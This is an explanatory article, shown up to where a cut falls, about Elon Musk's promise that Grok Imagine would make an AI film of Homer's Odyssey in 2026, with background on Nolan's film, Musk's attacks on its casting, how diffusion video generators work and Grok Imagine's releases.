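# Elon Musk's promise of an AI-made Odyssey film by the end of 2026

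## The poem, Nolan's film and Musk's video generator

On 22 July 2026 Elon Musk promised that Grok Imagine, his artificial intelligence company's image and video generator, would make a full-length film of Homer's *Odyssey* before the end of the year. Musk wrote that the film would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer", according to CNN's *Elon Musk says his Grok Imagine AI platform will make ‘historically accurate’* (2026). By early December 2026 seven minutes of it had come out, which the Grok Imagine account published on 23 October as "Episode 1" of a series. A cinema feature usually runs 80 minutes or longer. Musk's company worked on the episode with Wonder Studios, which specialises in AI production, and the director Dev Walker, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*.

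### The poem

The *Odyssey* is an ancient Greek epic of about 12,100 lines. It has 24 chapter-length parts called books, a division probably made by later editors. Greek tradition credited the poem to Homer, about whom nothing certain is known, and most scholars now date its composition to the late eighth or the seventh century BC. Quiroz-Gutierrez's description of the poem as "roughly 2,800-year-old" fits the early end of that range. Any single date is a simplification, because singers had performed tales of the Trojan War for generations before anyone wrote this one down.

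Odysseus, king of Ithaca, fought for ten years at Troy and has spent almost ten more trying to get home. The nymph Calypso keeps him on her island. In Ithaca, more than a hundred suitors are living off his estate and pressing his wife, Penelope, to marry one of them, while his son, Telemachus, sails to the mainland for news of him. The gods order Calypso to let Odysseus go. A storm wrecks his raft, and he comes ashore among the Phaeacians. He tells them how he blinded the one-eyed giant Polyphemus, met the witch Circe, who turned some of his men into pigs, visited the dead, sailed past the Sirens, and lost his last ship after the crew ate the Sun god's cattle. The Phaeacians take him home. Disguised as a beggar, he wins a contest with his own bow, kills the suitors with Telemachus's help, and reveals himself to Penelope.

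Homer tells these events out of order. The poem opens about ten years after the fall of Troy, and its first four books follow Telemachus. Odysseus first appears in person in Book 5, on Calypso's island, which is also the setting of the three-minute clip that Musk attached to the July promise. The best-known monsters come in Books 9 to 12, which Odysseus narrates, and from Book 13 almost everything takes place on Ithaca. The wooden horse, with which the Greeks took Troy, comes up only in songs and reminiscences. A film of the poem must therefore either keep Homer's order, with a very long flashback in the middle, or rearrange it. Nolan wrote a non-linear script and staged the sack of Troy in full.

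### Nolan's film

Christopher Nolan's previous film, *Oppenheimer* (2023), won the Academy Awards for best picture and best director. He began writing *The Odyssey* in March 2024, and Universal Pictures released it in the United States and Britain on 17 July 2026, two days after it first opened elsewhere. It runs for a little under three hours. Matt Damon plays Odysseus, with Anne Hathaway as Penelope, Tom Holland as Telemachus, Robert Pattinson as the chief suitor Antinous, Zendaya as the goddess Athena, Charlize Theron as Calypso and Samantha Morton as Circe. Lupita Nyong'o plays both Helen of Troy and her sister Clytemnestra. Elliot Page plays Sinon, a Greek soldier who does not appear in Homer's poem and whom Nolan took from Virgil's *Aeneid* and other myths.

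Filming took 91 days between February and August 2025. The shoot spanned six countries, with a cast and crew of thousands, according to Ammon News' *Grok releases the first seven minutes of its AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. The main locations were in Morocco, where the village of Aït Benhaddou stood in for Troy, and in Greece, Italy, Iceland, Scotland and Western Sahara. Nolan chose black-sand beaches in Iceland for the underworld and the Sicilian island of Favignana for the exteriors of Ithaca.

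Nolan and his cinematographer, Hoyte van Hoytema, shot the whole picture with IMAX film cameras, a first for a feature, and used more than two million feet of film. Nolan is known for practical effects, which a crew builds and photographs on set, and this film has many of them. The Cyclops combined a full-scale puppet, animatronics and a performance by the actor Bill Irwin. The effects company DNEG worked on about 400 shots, digitally augmented all of the Cyclops footage and created the six-headed monster Scylla almost entirely on computers.

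The film cost $250 million, according to Interaksyon's *‘The Odyssey’ brings in $264.1 million in worldwide ticket sales, studio says*. On the Sunday of the opening weekend, Coyle (2026), writing for the Associated Press, reported estimated ticket sales of $124.5 million domestically and $139.6 million overseas, a total of $264.1 million. A day later NBCUniversal, the studio's parent company, lowered the domestic estimate by $1 million and raised the foreign one, for a total of $263.8 million, in *Christopher Nolan's The Odyssey Tops the Global Box Office* (2026). By either total, it was Nolan's largest worldwide opening.

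In late October Quiroz-Gutierrez put the worldwide gross at $1.79 billion. *The Odyssey (2026)*, a page of box-office data on The Numbers, lists a higher total of $1,815,818,006, a little over a third of it from the domestic market. The higher total is 7.3 times the production budget, but cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales, so the multiple is a better guide to the size of the audience than to Universal's profit. Musk made the July promise five days after the American release, when the film was already a hit, and after repeated complaints on X about its casting, especially Nyong'o's.

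### Musk's companies and Grok Imagine

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He posted the promise on X, the social network he bought in 2022, which was called Twitter until 2023. In 2023 he founded xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business has since become SpaceXAI. Journalists adopted the new name at different times, so both names appear in coverage of the company behind Grok. On the day of the promise, The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie* (2026) still used the name xAI, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez used SpaceXAI in October.

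Grok Imagine is that company's image and video generator. It became available to the public in 2025 and has gone through several versions. The user types a prompt, which is a description of what should appear, and receives an image or a video at up to 1080p, the resolution of an ordinary high-definition television.

Musk's video generator produces sound together with the picture. In June 2026 Tomorrow's World Today named this as the feature that set the newest version apart, because the tool created dialogue, background noise and sound effects at once while most of its rivals made silent clips. The comparison was somewhat out of date, since Google's Veo 3 had generated sound with video since May 2025. The feature is still useful for a film full of speeches, because with silent clips the makers have to record or synthesise every voice separately and then match it to the lip movements in the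 clip.

Musk worded his promise as though Grok Imagine would make the film itself, but people operate the software. The Free Press Journal noted that a creative studio, Heavy Pulp, made the three-minute clip that prompted his post, and Episode 1 has a named director. Grok Imagine turns each request into one short piece of video. Someone has to write the prompts, discard the failures and edit the remaining pieces together.

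### How a video generator works

Most video generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from it. The general method is public, but companies seldom publish the full design of a commercial product, and Grok Imagine may differ in its details.

Engineers begin with a very large collection of videos, each with a caption that describes it. Video is bulky. Ten seconds at 1080p and 24 frames a second come to 240 pictures of about two million pixels each, or close to 500 million pixels. A first neural network therefore compresses every video into a much smaller block of numbers, which can be called x. The training program then draws a block of random numbers of the same size, ε, the equivalent of static on an old television, and mixes the two:

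x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

When t is 0 the mixture is the clean video, and when t is 1 it is pure noise. A second and much larger network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and from these it has to estimate the difference between the noise and the video:

v = ε − x

The program has the right answer because it made the mixture. It measures the error in the network's estimate and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the error would have been slightly smaller. Over a huge number of repetitions, the estimates become good even where noise covers almost everything. In those cases the caption is nearly the only evidence of what lies underneath, so the network learns to connect words with appearances and movements. For example, it has to connect "rowing" with a rhythm of strokes as well as the look of an oar.

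To make something new, the program runs the procedure backwards, with no real video under the noise. It draws fresh random numbers, sets t to 1 and supplies the user's prompt in place of a caption. The network estimates v as though there were a video to recover, and the program subtracts a small fraction of that estimate:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ·v

Here Δ is the step size. With fifty steps, Δ is 0.02, and t reaches 0 after the last step. The early steps set the scene's layout and larger movements, and the later ones fill in hair, cloth and the surface of water. A decoder then expands the compressed block into full-size frames.

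One refinement keeps the result close to the request. At each step the program obtains two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference between them:

v = v_without + w·(v_with − v_without)

If the weight w is 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. Larger values make videos follow the prompt more closely, but usually make them less varied and less natural.

A video generator responds to a single request with a clip, one continuous piece of video that is usually seconds long. Clips are short mainly because longer ones need much more computation. A typical network works on all the frames of a clip together, which helps a ship keep its shape as it crosses the picture. To do this, the network compares every part of the clip with every other part, so doubling the length requires about four times as many comparisons.

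A shot is a stretch of finished film between two cuts. In an AI-made film, a shot is usually one generated clip, or part of one if the editor trims away flaws such as a bad start or a hand that goes wrong near the end. Teslarati described an *Odyssey* trailer that David Thompson made with Grok Imagine in June 2026. It runs a little over two minutes and has 36 shots, which average about three and a half seconds each.

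Like AI video, Nolan's longer scenes had to be made in short pieces, because an IMAX camera holds only about three minutes of film and the actors had to stop while the crew reloaded. When they resumed, Damon looked the same, with the beard he had spent a year growing. A basic video generator carries nothing over from one request to the next. Two requests for "a bearded sailor at the oar" start from different noise and will usually produce two different sailors.

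Makers get around this by supplying pictures along with the words. In image-to-video, the user provides a starting picture and a written instruction, and the generator produces a clip that sets the picture in motion. If the picture already shows the right man on the right deck, the network has much less to fill in. Users can also supply reference images, which are pictures of a character, object or place that should look the same in many clips. A reference image need not be the opening frame. For example, a portrait of Odysseus against a plain wall can guide a clip in which he stands on a beach at night, seen from the side. The network uses these images alongside the prompt to guide the removal of noise, but it still estimates the likeness afresh for every clip.

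## Musk's objections to the casting of Nolan's film

As late as 2024, Musk called Nolan "awesome" and spoke warmly of *Oppenheimer*, according to Oligarch Watch's *Elon Musk’s descent into racist absurdity*. This newsletter article is hostile to Musk but has the fullest record of his posts about *The Odyssey*. But during the Academy Awards ceremony in March 2024, at which *Oppenheimer* won best picture, he wrote that an Oscar "now just means you won the woke contest", as PinkNews reported in *Elon Musk widely mocked for calling the Oscars a ‘woke contest’* (2024). A year later he criticized the Academy's diversity rules and argued that only merit should count, according to Business Today's *'Not best with...'* (2025).

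### What Musk posted

Musk's first known post about the casting came on Saturday 31 January 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Elon Musk slams Hollywood filmmaker Christopher Nolan over 'woke casting'*), when he wrote, "Chris Nolan has lost his integrity." Nyong'o had joined the cast in November 2024, but her role was still a matter of rumour, and Musk's post mentioned neither her nor Helen. He was replying to another user's post, quoted in *Why is Elon Musk taking aim at Christopher Nolan's casting decisions* (Mouriquand, 2026), which said that Helen was "fair skinned, blonde", that men went to war over her beauty, and that casting which made nonsense of this premise was "an insult to the author". In many of Musk's later posts, too, another user makes the argument and Musk adds a word or two of assent.

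He returned to the subject in May, and Oligarch Watch counted 45 posts protesting Nyong'o's casting in the days after 10 May. On 12 May, *Time* published a profile in which Nolan confirmed that she would play both Helen and Clytemnestra. The conservative commentator Matt Walsh responded that nobody on the planet considered Nyong'o the most beautiful woman in the world, and that Nolan was a coward who feared being called racist. Musk replied "True", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Questions Lupita Nyong’o’s Beauty in Reignited Crusade Against ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). The same day he called the 2004 film *Troy* "an epic movie".

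Also on 12 May, Musk said of Nolan's motive, "He wants the awards." The Washington Times (2026) reported this as his answer to a user who asked why directors were "so keen to race swap white characters". Fox News instead linked it to a post about the Academy's diversity requirements.

The accusations grew harsher over the next ten days. Musk answered "True" to posts describing the film as "racist against Greek people and their cultural heritage", according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk joins backlash against Christopher Nolan’s The Odyssey film*. He argued that giving a Black woman the part of a White woman "in a foundational work of European literature" was "no more right than casting a White man to play Shaka Zulu". On 15 May he wrote that Nolan had "desecrated the Odyssey" to qualify for an Academy Award. He also demanded to know who had "added DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]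 lies to Academy Awards eligibility".

On Friday 22 May, *Elle* magazine released a picture of Nyong'o as Clytemnestra. One user commented, "if this lady is Greek then I’m the president of Nigeria", and Musk responded, "Chris Nolan is an anti-White racist." Miansoni (2026) reported the exchange that day in *'A mythological story'*. *Elon Musk Says Grok Will Make an AI ‘Odyssey’ Film* (Ritman, 2026) dates Musk's remark to March, which is probably a mistake, since the picture had not yet been released.

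Musk attacked Elliot Page, who is transgender, over a part he does not play. In May a rumour spread that Page would play Achilles, the greatest Greek warrior at Troy, and Musk called the idea "One of the dumbest and twisted things I've ever heard". He also called a meme mocking Page's strength a "banger"; the meme, described by TheWrap, dared Achilles to open a pickle jar. Achilles appears in Homer's *Odyssey* only as a ghost among the dead, and this was the rumoured role, according to Reality Tea's *Elon Musk Slams Elliot Page’s Achilles Role Rumors in The Odyssey*. Page's actual role, Sinon, became known in late June, according to Out.

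Musk kept objecting until the film opened. The historian Tom Holland, who hosts the podcast *The Rest Is History* and shares a name with the actor who plays Telemachus, defended the film after attending the premiere. According to Far Out's *Christopher Nolan says ‘The Odyssey’ backlash is “irrelevant”*, Musk called him "such a cuck", a slang insult for a weak man.

### Homer's Helen and Greek heritage

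Musk never set out his case at length. The best version of it begins with the argument that a director who uses Homer's title should be somewhat faithful to Homer's descriptions, and that Helen's looks matter more than most because they start the war. Homer does call her "white-armed", and Reality Tea's *Lupita Nyong’o Speaks Out Amid Elon Musk’s The Odyssey Casting Remarks* linked much of the criticism to that phrase. Many defenders of the film answered that Helen is a myth, but a reader can still expect an adaptation to follow an author's description of an invented woman.

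Homer gives little physical description of Helen against which to judge the casting. "White-armed" is a stock epithet that he also gives to goddesses and other women, and the "face that launched a thousand ships", which the January post quoted, comes from Christopher Marlowe's play *Doctor Faustus*, written some two thousand years later. Directors have long interpreted Helen's beauty in different ways. Mouriquand pointed out that Orson Welles cast the Black singer and actress Eartha Kitt as Helen on a Paris stage in 1950. If the standard is faithfulness to Homer, adding Sinon from Virgil is a larger departure than an actor's skin colour.

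The comparison with Shaka Zulu is even weaker as an appeal to history, because Shaka was a real king who died in 1828, whereas in the best-known version of Helen's birth, as Mouriquand recounted, she hatches from an egg after Zeus takes the form of a swan. But the comparison can also be about who inherits a story, in which case people who would object to a white actor playing an African hero should allow Greeks a similar claim on Helen. The Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) described accusations that Hollywood was sidelining Hellenic heritage in favour of modern identity politics. Critics who wanted the same rule for European and African stories also brought up Nyong'o's withdrawal from *The Woman King*, a 2022 film about the women warriors of Dahomey in West Africa, and her earlier comments on cultural representation, as Cosmic Book News noted in *Elliot Page as Achilles?*.

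The complaint about Greek heritage is coherent, but anyone who makes it also has to object to Damon, Hathaway and Holland, none of whom is Greek. Musk endorsed the complaint but recommended *Troy*, in which the German actress Diane Kruger plays Helen. In his own posts, he defended a "White" Helen. Oligarch Watch quotes the classicist Denise Eileen McCoskey, who wrote in 2020 that the Greeks and Romans did not treat skin colour as the source of racial identity.

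### The Academy's inclusion standards

Musk's claim that Nolan needed a diverse cast to be eligible for an Oscar is easier to check, because the rules are public. The Academy introduced them in 2020 and has applied them in full since the 2024 awards, according to IBTimes UK's *'DEI Lies'*. They cover only best picture. A film must meet two of the four standards in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Representation and Inclusion Standards*:

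| Standard | What it concerns | Ways to meet it (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| A | The screen | A lead or significant supporting actor from an underrepresented racial or ethnic group; at least 30% of the remaining actors from two or more underrepresented groups, which can include women; or a story centred on such a group |
| B | The crew | Two department heads from underrepresented groups, at least one of them from a racial or ethnic group on the Academy's list; six other crew members from such racial or ethnic groups; or 30% of the whole crew from two or more underrepresented groups |
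| C | Access to the industry | Paid apprenticeships and internships, or training for crew, for people from underrepresented groups |
| D | The company's staff | More than one senior executive or consultant from underrepresented groups in areas such as marketing and distribution |

Only Standard A concerns casting. Standards C and D apply to the studio or distributor, so a company that meets both qualifies all its films. A film with an entirely white and male cast could therefore still qualify, as No Film School explained in *The Internet is Wrong About the Oscars’ Diversity Rules and 'The Odyssey'*. Studios file their answers in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell which standards Universal will use. Even if it chose Standard A, it would not need a Black Helen, because Zendaya plays Athena and Himesh Patel, a British actor of Indian descent, has a prominent part in Odysseus's crew.

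*Variety* went further, judging that every best-picture winner since the silent film *Wings* would pass, in an analysis quoted by Oligarch Watch. That analysis must involve some guesswork about who worked at a 1920s studio. *Oppenheimer* is better evidence, because it won with white actors in its leading parts in the first year the rules were compulsory. TheWrap's *More Than a Third of Oscar-Qualifying Films This Year Are Not Eligible* reported that 116 films that qualified for other Oscars in the second year were ineligible for best picture, but that the inclusion standards did not seem to have shut out any serious contender. Some of the 116 had probably never applied.

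The Dallas Express' *How DEI Standards Are Rewriting Oscars History* makes a more careful criticism of the rules, objecting that the criteria have little to do with a film's quality. A critic could add that the rules may influence directors without excluding anyone, since the Academy says it wants to encourage representation on screen and directors want its members' votes. That might be true of Hollywood in general, but it would not show what Nolan was thinking, and Musk made a different claim, about eligibility.

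### The charges of racism and transphobia

Journalists described the campaign as racist from the start. Mouriquand called the racist implications of the January post "glaring" and reported that other users accused Musk of amplifying racist content. After the exchange with Walsh, IBTimes UK's *Is Elon Musk a Racist?* argued that Musk's one-word reply, "True", appeared to endorse both Walsh's judgement of Nyong'o's looks and the theory that Nolan had cast her out of fear. That post was about whether anyone could find Nyong'o beautiful, so Homer's text has no bearing on it.

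Oligarch Watch made the broadest accusation, that the posts were part of an "embrace of white nationalist dogma". It cited Musk's statement in January that "Whites are a rapidly dying minority" and his endorsement that month of a post that called white solidarity "the only way to survive". It also cited a *Washington Post* analysis, which found that Musk had referred to race in about 850 posts over seven months. This evidence concerns Musk's wider views and makes it harder to read his remarks on Helen as purely literary, but it does not establish the motives of everyone who disliked the casting.

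The charge of transphobia rests mainly on the pickle-jar meme, which TheWrap called a transphobic joke, and on the remark about Achilles. Ritman wrote that Musk had supported transphobic posts about Page, and Out counted him among "avowed transphobes". Oligarch Watch noted that Musk wrote "The woke mind virus killed my son" during the same run of posts. He was referring to his estranged daughter, Vivian Wilson, who is transgender and alive.

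### Replies from Nolan and the cast

Nolan answered some critics before he answered Musk. In the *Time* profile of 12 May, he said he cast the rapper Travis Scott as a bard to acknowledge the poem's origins in oral poetry, which he considers "analogous to rap", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. For the costumes and armour, he said he looked for "the best speculation" about the ancient past, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

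Nyong'o replied in *Elle* on 21 May, according to Us Weekly's *Lupita Nyong'o Reacts to Don Jr., Elon Musk Backlash Over 'Odyssey' Casting*. "This is a mythological story," she said, and called the cast "representative of the world". She said she would not spend her time on a defence because the criticism would exist whether or not she engaged with it. Nolan told the magazine that she had been his first choice and that the role needed her strength and poise. This is the only direct evidence of why he cast her, though a director promoting a film would be expected to say something similar.

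Nolan told *The Telegraph* that arguments about a film before people have seen it are "always irrelevant". Gay Express' *Christopher Nolan Dismisses Backlash At Elliot Page's Casting In The Odyssey* (2026) dates the remark to 10 July. He said ten years on Batman had taught him to honour the original "by interpreting it in the strongest way you personally can". In the longer version in The A.V. Club's *Christopher Nolan says Odyssey whiners have nothing on rabid Batman fans*, he adds that fans who would have done things differently still enjoyed "the sincerity of the attempt". His reply works better against the complaints about Page, whose critics had the wrong character, than against those about Nyong'o, whose critics had known since May which parts she would play.

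As the film reached cinemas, Nolan told Tabberer in *‘The Odyssey’* that he had wanted Page to "put a face on the tragedy of war". PinkNews' *Elliot Page says he had unique advantage in gruelling The Odyssey filming* (2026) reports that Page had been "terrified" of playing Sinon badly and saw the character as someone who confronts Odysseus with the war's brutality. Castmate John Leguizamo said in late July that the diverse cast was "symbolic of the real world" and that he did not understand people who "hate-monger", Hola reported.

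Opinions among people who had seen the film were more varied than a split between Musk's side and Nolan's. In *Allison Glazebrook discusses the portrayal of women in Christopher Nolan’s The Odyssey*, the classicist Glazebrook (2026) called the casting of Nyong'o and Page "bold and exciting" but found the portrayal of women disappointing. The columnist Michelle Goldberg observed that some conservatives now saw nothing particularly woke in the film, and thought its morality more Christian than pagan.

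Before the release, Far Out reported that the trailer had more than 600,000 dislikes on YouTube. The film then took about $1.8 billion, so the campaign did not keep a very large audience away. Ticket sales don't measure how many people stayed away because of the casting, how many went because of the row, or how many disliked the choice of Helen and went anyway. They are also not evidence of whether that choice suits Homer's poem. Most of the money came from outside the domestic market, where ticket buyers may have cared little about an argument over American awards rules.

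## Grok Imagine's first year and the earlier promises of AI films

Musk predicted AI-made films almost four months before his first known post about Nolan's casting. According to Ganguly's *Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year*, he wrote on 6 October 2025 that Grok would make a movie "that is at least watchable" before the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027". He was replying to an X account that had praised Grok Imagine's "realistic movie scenes". He set a deadline and a low standard of quality but didn't specify a length or subject. Grok Imagine was then about two months old, and its clips lasted a few seconds.

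### From the launch to version 1.0

xAI released Grok Imagine in August 2025 as a beta, or test version, for people who paid for X Premium. Gupta, in *Elon Musk challenges Google, OpenAI with new text-to-video feature on Grok*, presented it as a competitor to Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora. Version 0.9 followed on 7 October, a week after OpenAI released Sora 2. Startup Recipe reproduced xAI's posts, which referred to the original release as version 0.1 and listed improvements in picture quality, movement and sound. Characters could now speak or sing with matching lip movements, and xAI offered the new version free in all its products.

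One of these posts advertised "cinematic experiences straight out of the box—no editing required". That was true only of single clips, because a story longer than a few seconds still required editing.

A user soon remade a scene from the 2008 film *Iron Man*, with a Musk lookalike as the hero and missiles labelled "Grok" destroying targets named after rival products. Musk shared it with the comment "Not bad for Grok Imagine version 0.9", IBTimes UK reported. The following June, he shared the Homeric trailers, which a user had also made.

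On 13 November Musk wrote that 15-second videos and "much improved sound" were coming "by next week". A week later, a tester posted a 15-second battle scene and the prompt used to make it. The prompt described a soldier firing a rifle, a shaky handheld camera that zooms in on the gun and then pans across the battlefield, and a large aircraft hovering overhead. IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes* (2025) treated Musk's promise as kept. Ordinary users seem to have waited longer for 15-second videos. When xAI launched version 1.0 on 2 February 2026, it still presented 10-second videos as new, saying the update "unlocks 10-second videos, 720p resolution, and dramatically better audio" (Social Media Today, 2026).

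Developers could generate clips of up to 15 seconds, compared with 10 in xAI's own apps, through an API that xAI had opened on 28 January. The API lets other companies' software send requests to the generator. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the price as $4.20 a minute with sound. Google's Veo 3.1 Preview cost $12 a minute and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro $30. Users could start from text, an image or an existing video, and could ask for changes to a video, such as the removal of an object. The generator took an average of 110 seconds to return a video, about a quarter of Sora 2 Pro's time but longer than some other rivals took. xAI disclosed nothing about how it had built the model.

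Version 1.0 also did well in independent rankings. The firm Artificial Analysis ranks video models by asking viewers which of two unlabeled clips they prefer. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) reproduced the firm's text-to-video ranking, in which Grok Imagine was first, Veo 3.1 Fast fourth and Sora 2 Pro ninth. Another ranking, LM Arena, placed it first for image-to-video but fourth for text-to-video.

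LM Arena expresses its results as Elo scores, a system from chess in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side will win. For image-to-video, Grok Imagine had 1,400 points and Veo 3.1 had 1,395. The expected share of wins for the leader is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−5/400)) ≈ 0.507

Viewers would therefore prefer Grok Imagine's clip to Google's in about 507 of every 1,000 comparisons, which is practically a tie. Grok Imagine also cost about a third as much, an advantage for people who discard much of what they generate. The rankings are weaker evidence about films, because viewers in these tests judge one short clip at a time and can't notice whether a character has a different face in the next scene.

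xAI launched version 1.0 in the middle of a scandal over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok without their consent; the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about three million revealing pictures, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to TechSpot (2026). xAI put some features behind a paywall and said it had improved its safeguards, as eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* reported, while the European Commission opened an investigation and several countries imposed bans. In February xAI's executives claimed that Grok Imagine was making 50 million videos a day, but TechBriefly's *xAI details product roadmap for Grok and Macrohard in public video* (2026) noted that the company's usage figures were hard to separate from a surge of deepfake pornography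 on X.

### The end of Sora and the release of version 1.5

OpenAI discontinued Sora in March 2026. Musk responded that "the next Grok Imagine release will be epic" and said, "We are doubling down." Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) dates his post to 25 March. Musk promised investment in the generator but gave no date and did not mention films. OpenAI now marks Sora's functions as "deprecated" in its developer instructions, the usual label for features that a company plans to remove.

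The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5 with image-to-video generation at 720p resolution* attributed OpenAI's decision to limited resources and, probably, the lack of a business model. If that is right, Musk was expanding in a business that a larger rival had failed to make profitable.

xAI previewed Grok Imagine Video 1.5 at the beginning of June and released it generally on 16 June. In xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), the company promised clearer speech, sound effects that "land on the action" and fewer distortions in moving figures. A faster variant made a six-second video at 720p in about 25 seconds, where the previous model had needed more than 40.

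The longest clip was still 15 seconds, according to *Elon Musk's xAI-generated Iliad trailer takes a swipe at Nolan's Odyssey*, an article from Indian Television Dot Com. The article also reported that version 1.5 was first in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

In some respects version 1.5 could do less than its predecessor. xAI's *Video Overview* shows that by May the older model accepted text alone, a starting picture or a set of reference images. It could also extend a finished clip from its last frame by 2 to 10 seconds, to a maximum of 25 seconds after one extension. The preview of version 1.5 did not accept text-only requests, according to *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a comparison by AI/ML API, which resells access to both models. At 720p the preview cost 14 cents a second, twice the old price. Kasanmascheff (2026),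 in *AI VIdeo*, considered resolution the main limit, because several rivals already offered 1080p and professional studios' clients would expect it.

An update on 31 July, nine days after the July promise, closed most of these gaps. By then the company was releasing models under the name SpaceXAI, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used on 8 July, but its website still used the name xAI. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) announced text-only requests, 1080p and up to seven reference images, each of which sets how one thing looks, such as a face or a room. Users could also add a voice reference to keep a character's voice the same across scenes. This may have been the most useful addition for a film with long conversations, such as the *Odyssey*, since viewers notice a changed voice as readily as a changed face.

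Prices in the table are for the API. The figures for version 1.5 come from xAI's developer page, *grok-imagine-video-1.5*. xAI presented 720p as new in version 1.0, so version 0.9 presumably had a lower resolution. All four releases generated sound together with the video.

| Release | Date | Longest clip | Highest resolution | What the user could supply | Price per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
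| 0.9 | October 2025 | About 6 seconds | Below 720p | Text or an image | No API; free, with more features for subscribers |
| 1.0 | January–February 2026 | 10 seconds in the apps, 15 through the API | 720p | Text, an image or a video | $0.05 at 480p, $0.07 at 720p |
| 1.5 | June 2026 | 15 seconds | 720p | A starting image with text | $0.08 at 480p, $0.14 at 720p |
| 1.5 with references | 31 July 2026 | 15 seconds | 1080p | Text, a starting image, reference images and voices | As in June, plus $0.25 at 1080p |

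By mid-November users could supply 14 reference images and three voices, according to xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, which also lists a "Lite" model from 2 cents a second. They could also fix the first and last frames of a clip and up to four moments in between. xAI's *Video Generation* still gives 15 seconds as the maximum length, and it limits requests with reference images to 720p. Film-makers therefore could not get the sharpest picture in the same clip as they used reference images, the most direct way to keep a character's face the same.

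At these prices, the generator is a small part of the cost of a long film. Ninety minutes of output costs $756 at 720p and $1,350 at 1080p. A film-maker who used only one clip in ten would pay about $13,500 at 1080p, plus the cost of the hours spent sorting through the clips.

### The *Iliad* trailer

Musk posted the first of the two Homeric trailers on 4 June, about two weeks after he called Nolan "an anti-White racist". He introduced it as an "Iliad (Troy) trailer made by Grok Imagine 1.5". It lasts 40 seconds and shows burning cities, warships, speeches before battle and large armies fighting, with white actors' faces on all the heroes. Greek Reporter's *Elon Musk Fuels Odyssey Casting Debate With AI Trailer* (2026) reported that it had more than 18.4 million views. Musk did not mention Nolan in the post, but Greek Reporter linked the trailer to the argument about Helen because of its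 timing and all-white cast.

The trailer also shows the Greeks building the wooden horse, which is not in the *Iliad*. The poem ends before the city falls, with the funeral of Hector, the Trojans' best fighter. The horse does appear in *Troy*, the 2004 film that Musk had praised in May.

Heavy Pulp, the trailer's maker, wrote on X that the project had been fun. Musk answered, "Want to make a full movie?" and Heavy Pulp replied that it was already in. Until then Musk had made predictions about what Grok would be able to do, but now he was asking a particular person to make a film with it. In Greek Reporter's account of the exchange, neither side mentioned money, a length or a date.

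### The *Odyssey* trailer

xAI's announcement of 16 June credits "David Thompson (@heavypulp)", so Heavy Pulp is the name Thompson uses on X, and both trailers are his. He may have had help, but xAI credits nobody else. Greek Reporter described Heavy Pulp as a creative studio and Indian Television Dot Com as a digital artist, while Teslarati credited the *Odyssey* trailer to Thompson.

xAI featured Thompson's *Odyssey* trailer in that announcement and promoted it on X the next day. It opens with a concept board, a summary of the intended look, which asks for the texture of 35mm film and classical framing. Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood* (2026) compared the result to a Hollywood blockbuster of the 1970s. A bloodied helmet lies on a battlefield, chariots charge, and a grieving warrior makes a speech on a rocking ship. According to Tomorrow's World Today,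 viewers noticed above all that the characters kept the same faces throughout.

The company wrote that Thompson had made the trailer "entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5". It published a behind-the-scenes video but did not say in writing how many clips he had discarded or how long the work had taken. At the time, version 1.5 needed a still image to start from, so Thompson had to make or find one before he could generate a clip. The video model could not produce these stills, which probably came from Grok Imagine's separate image generator.

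This probably explains much of the consistency that impressed viewers. Thompson could keep a character looking the same mostly while preparing the stills, by rejecting any that didn't match.

Thompson also had to describe the movement in each clip, pick the best attempts and arrange 36 shots into a trailer. The editing and suspense, which Teslarati took as signs of what Grok could do, were largely his contribution, although The Decoder reported that users could by then stitch several shots into a longer scene.

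Musk commented on the trailer on 17 June, writing "Full movies by the end of this year". The deadline was the same as in October, when he had expected one movie that was "at least watchable", with good ones to follow in 2027. This time he wrote of movies in the plural and gave no warning about their quality. He also didn't define "full". A 45-minute film would pass the Academy's threshold for a feature but would be shorter than most cinema audiences expect.

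A trailer is a favourable test for a video generator because its shots are short and viewers expect it to jump between places and times, which makes slight changes in a ship or a room easy to miss. At the pace of Thompson's trailer, a 90-minute film would need about 1,500 shots, and many would have to show the same people talking in the same room. Tomorrow's World Today pointed out that a film also needs a script with a story and pacing that hold an audience for an hour and a half. Thompson had shown that one skilled person could make two attractive minutes of video with Grok Imagine, but Musk's forecast depended on the same method working at more than forty times that length.

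Value the Markets' *Elon Musk Aims for AI-Generated Feature Films with Grok* credited Musk with a more specific plan on 20 June. It claimed that he intended to make a full-length film by 2027, "beginning with an adaptation of Alice in Wonderland", but cited no post, interview or demonstration. xAI did not mention *Alice* when it released version 1.5 on 16 June or when it updated the model on 31 July, and Musk's forecast of 17 June was a comment on the *Odyssey* trailer. Without a primary source, the *Alice* film should not be counted among his promises.

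## The promise of 22 July 2026

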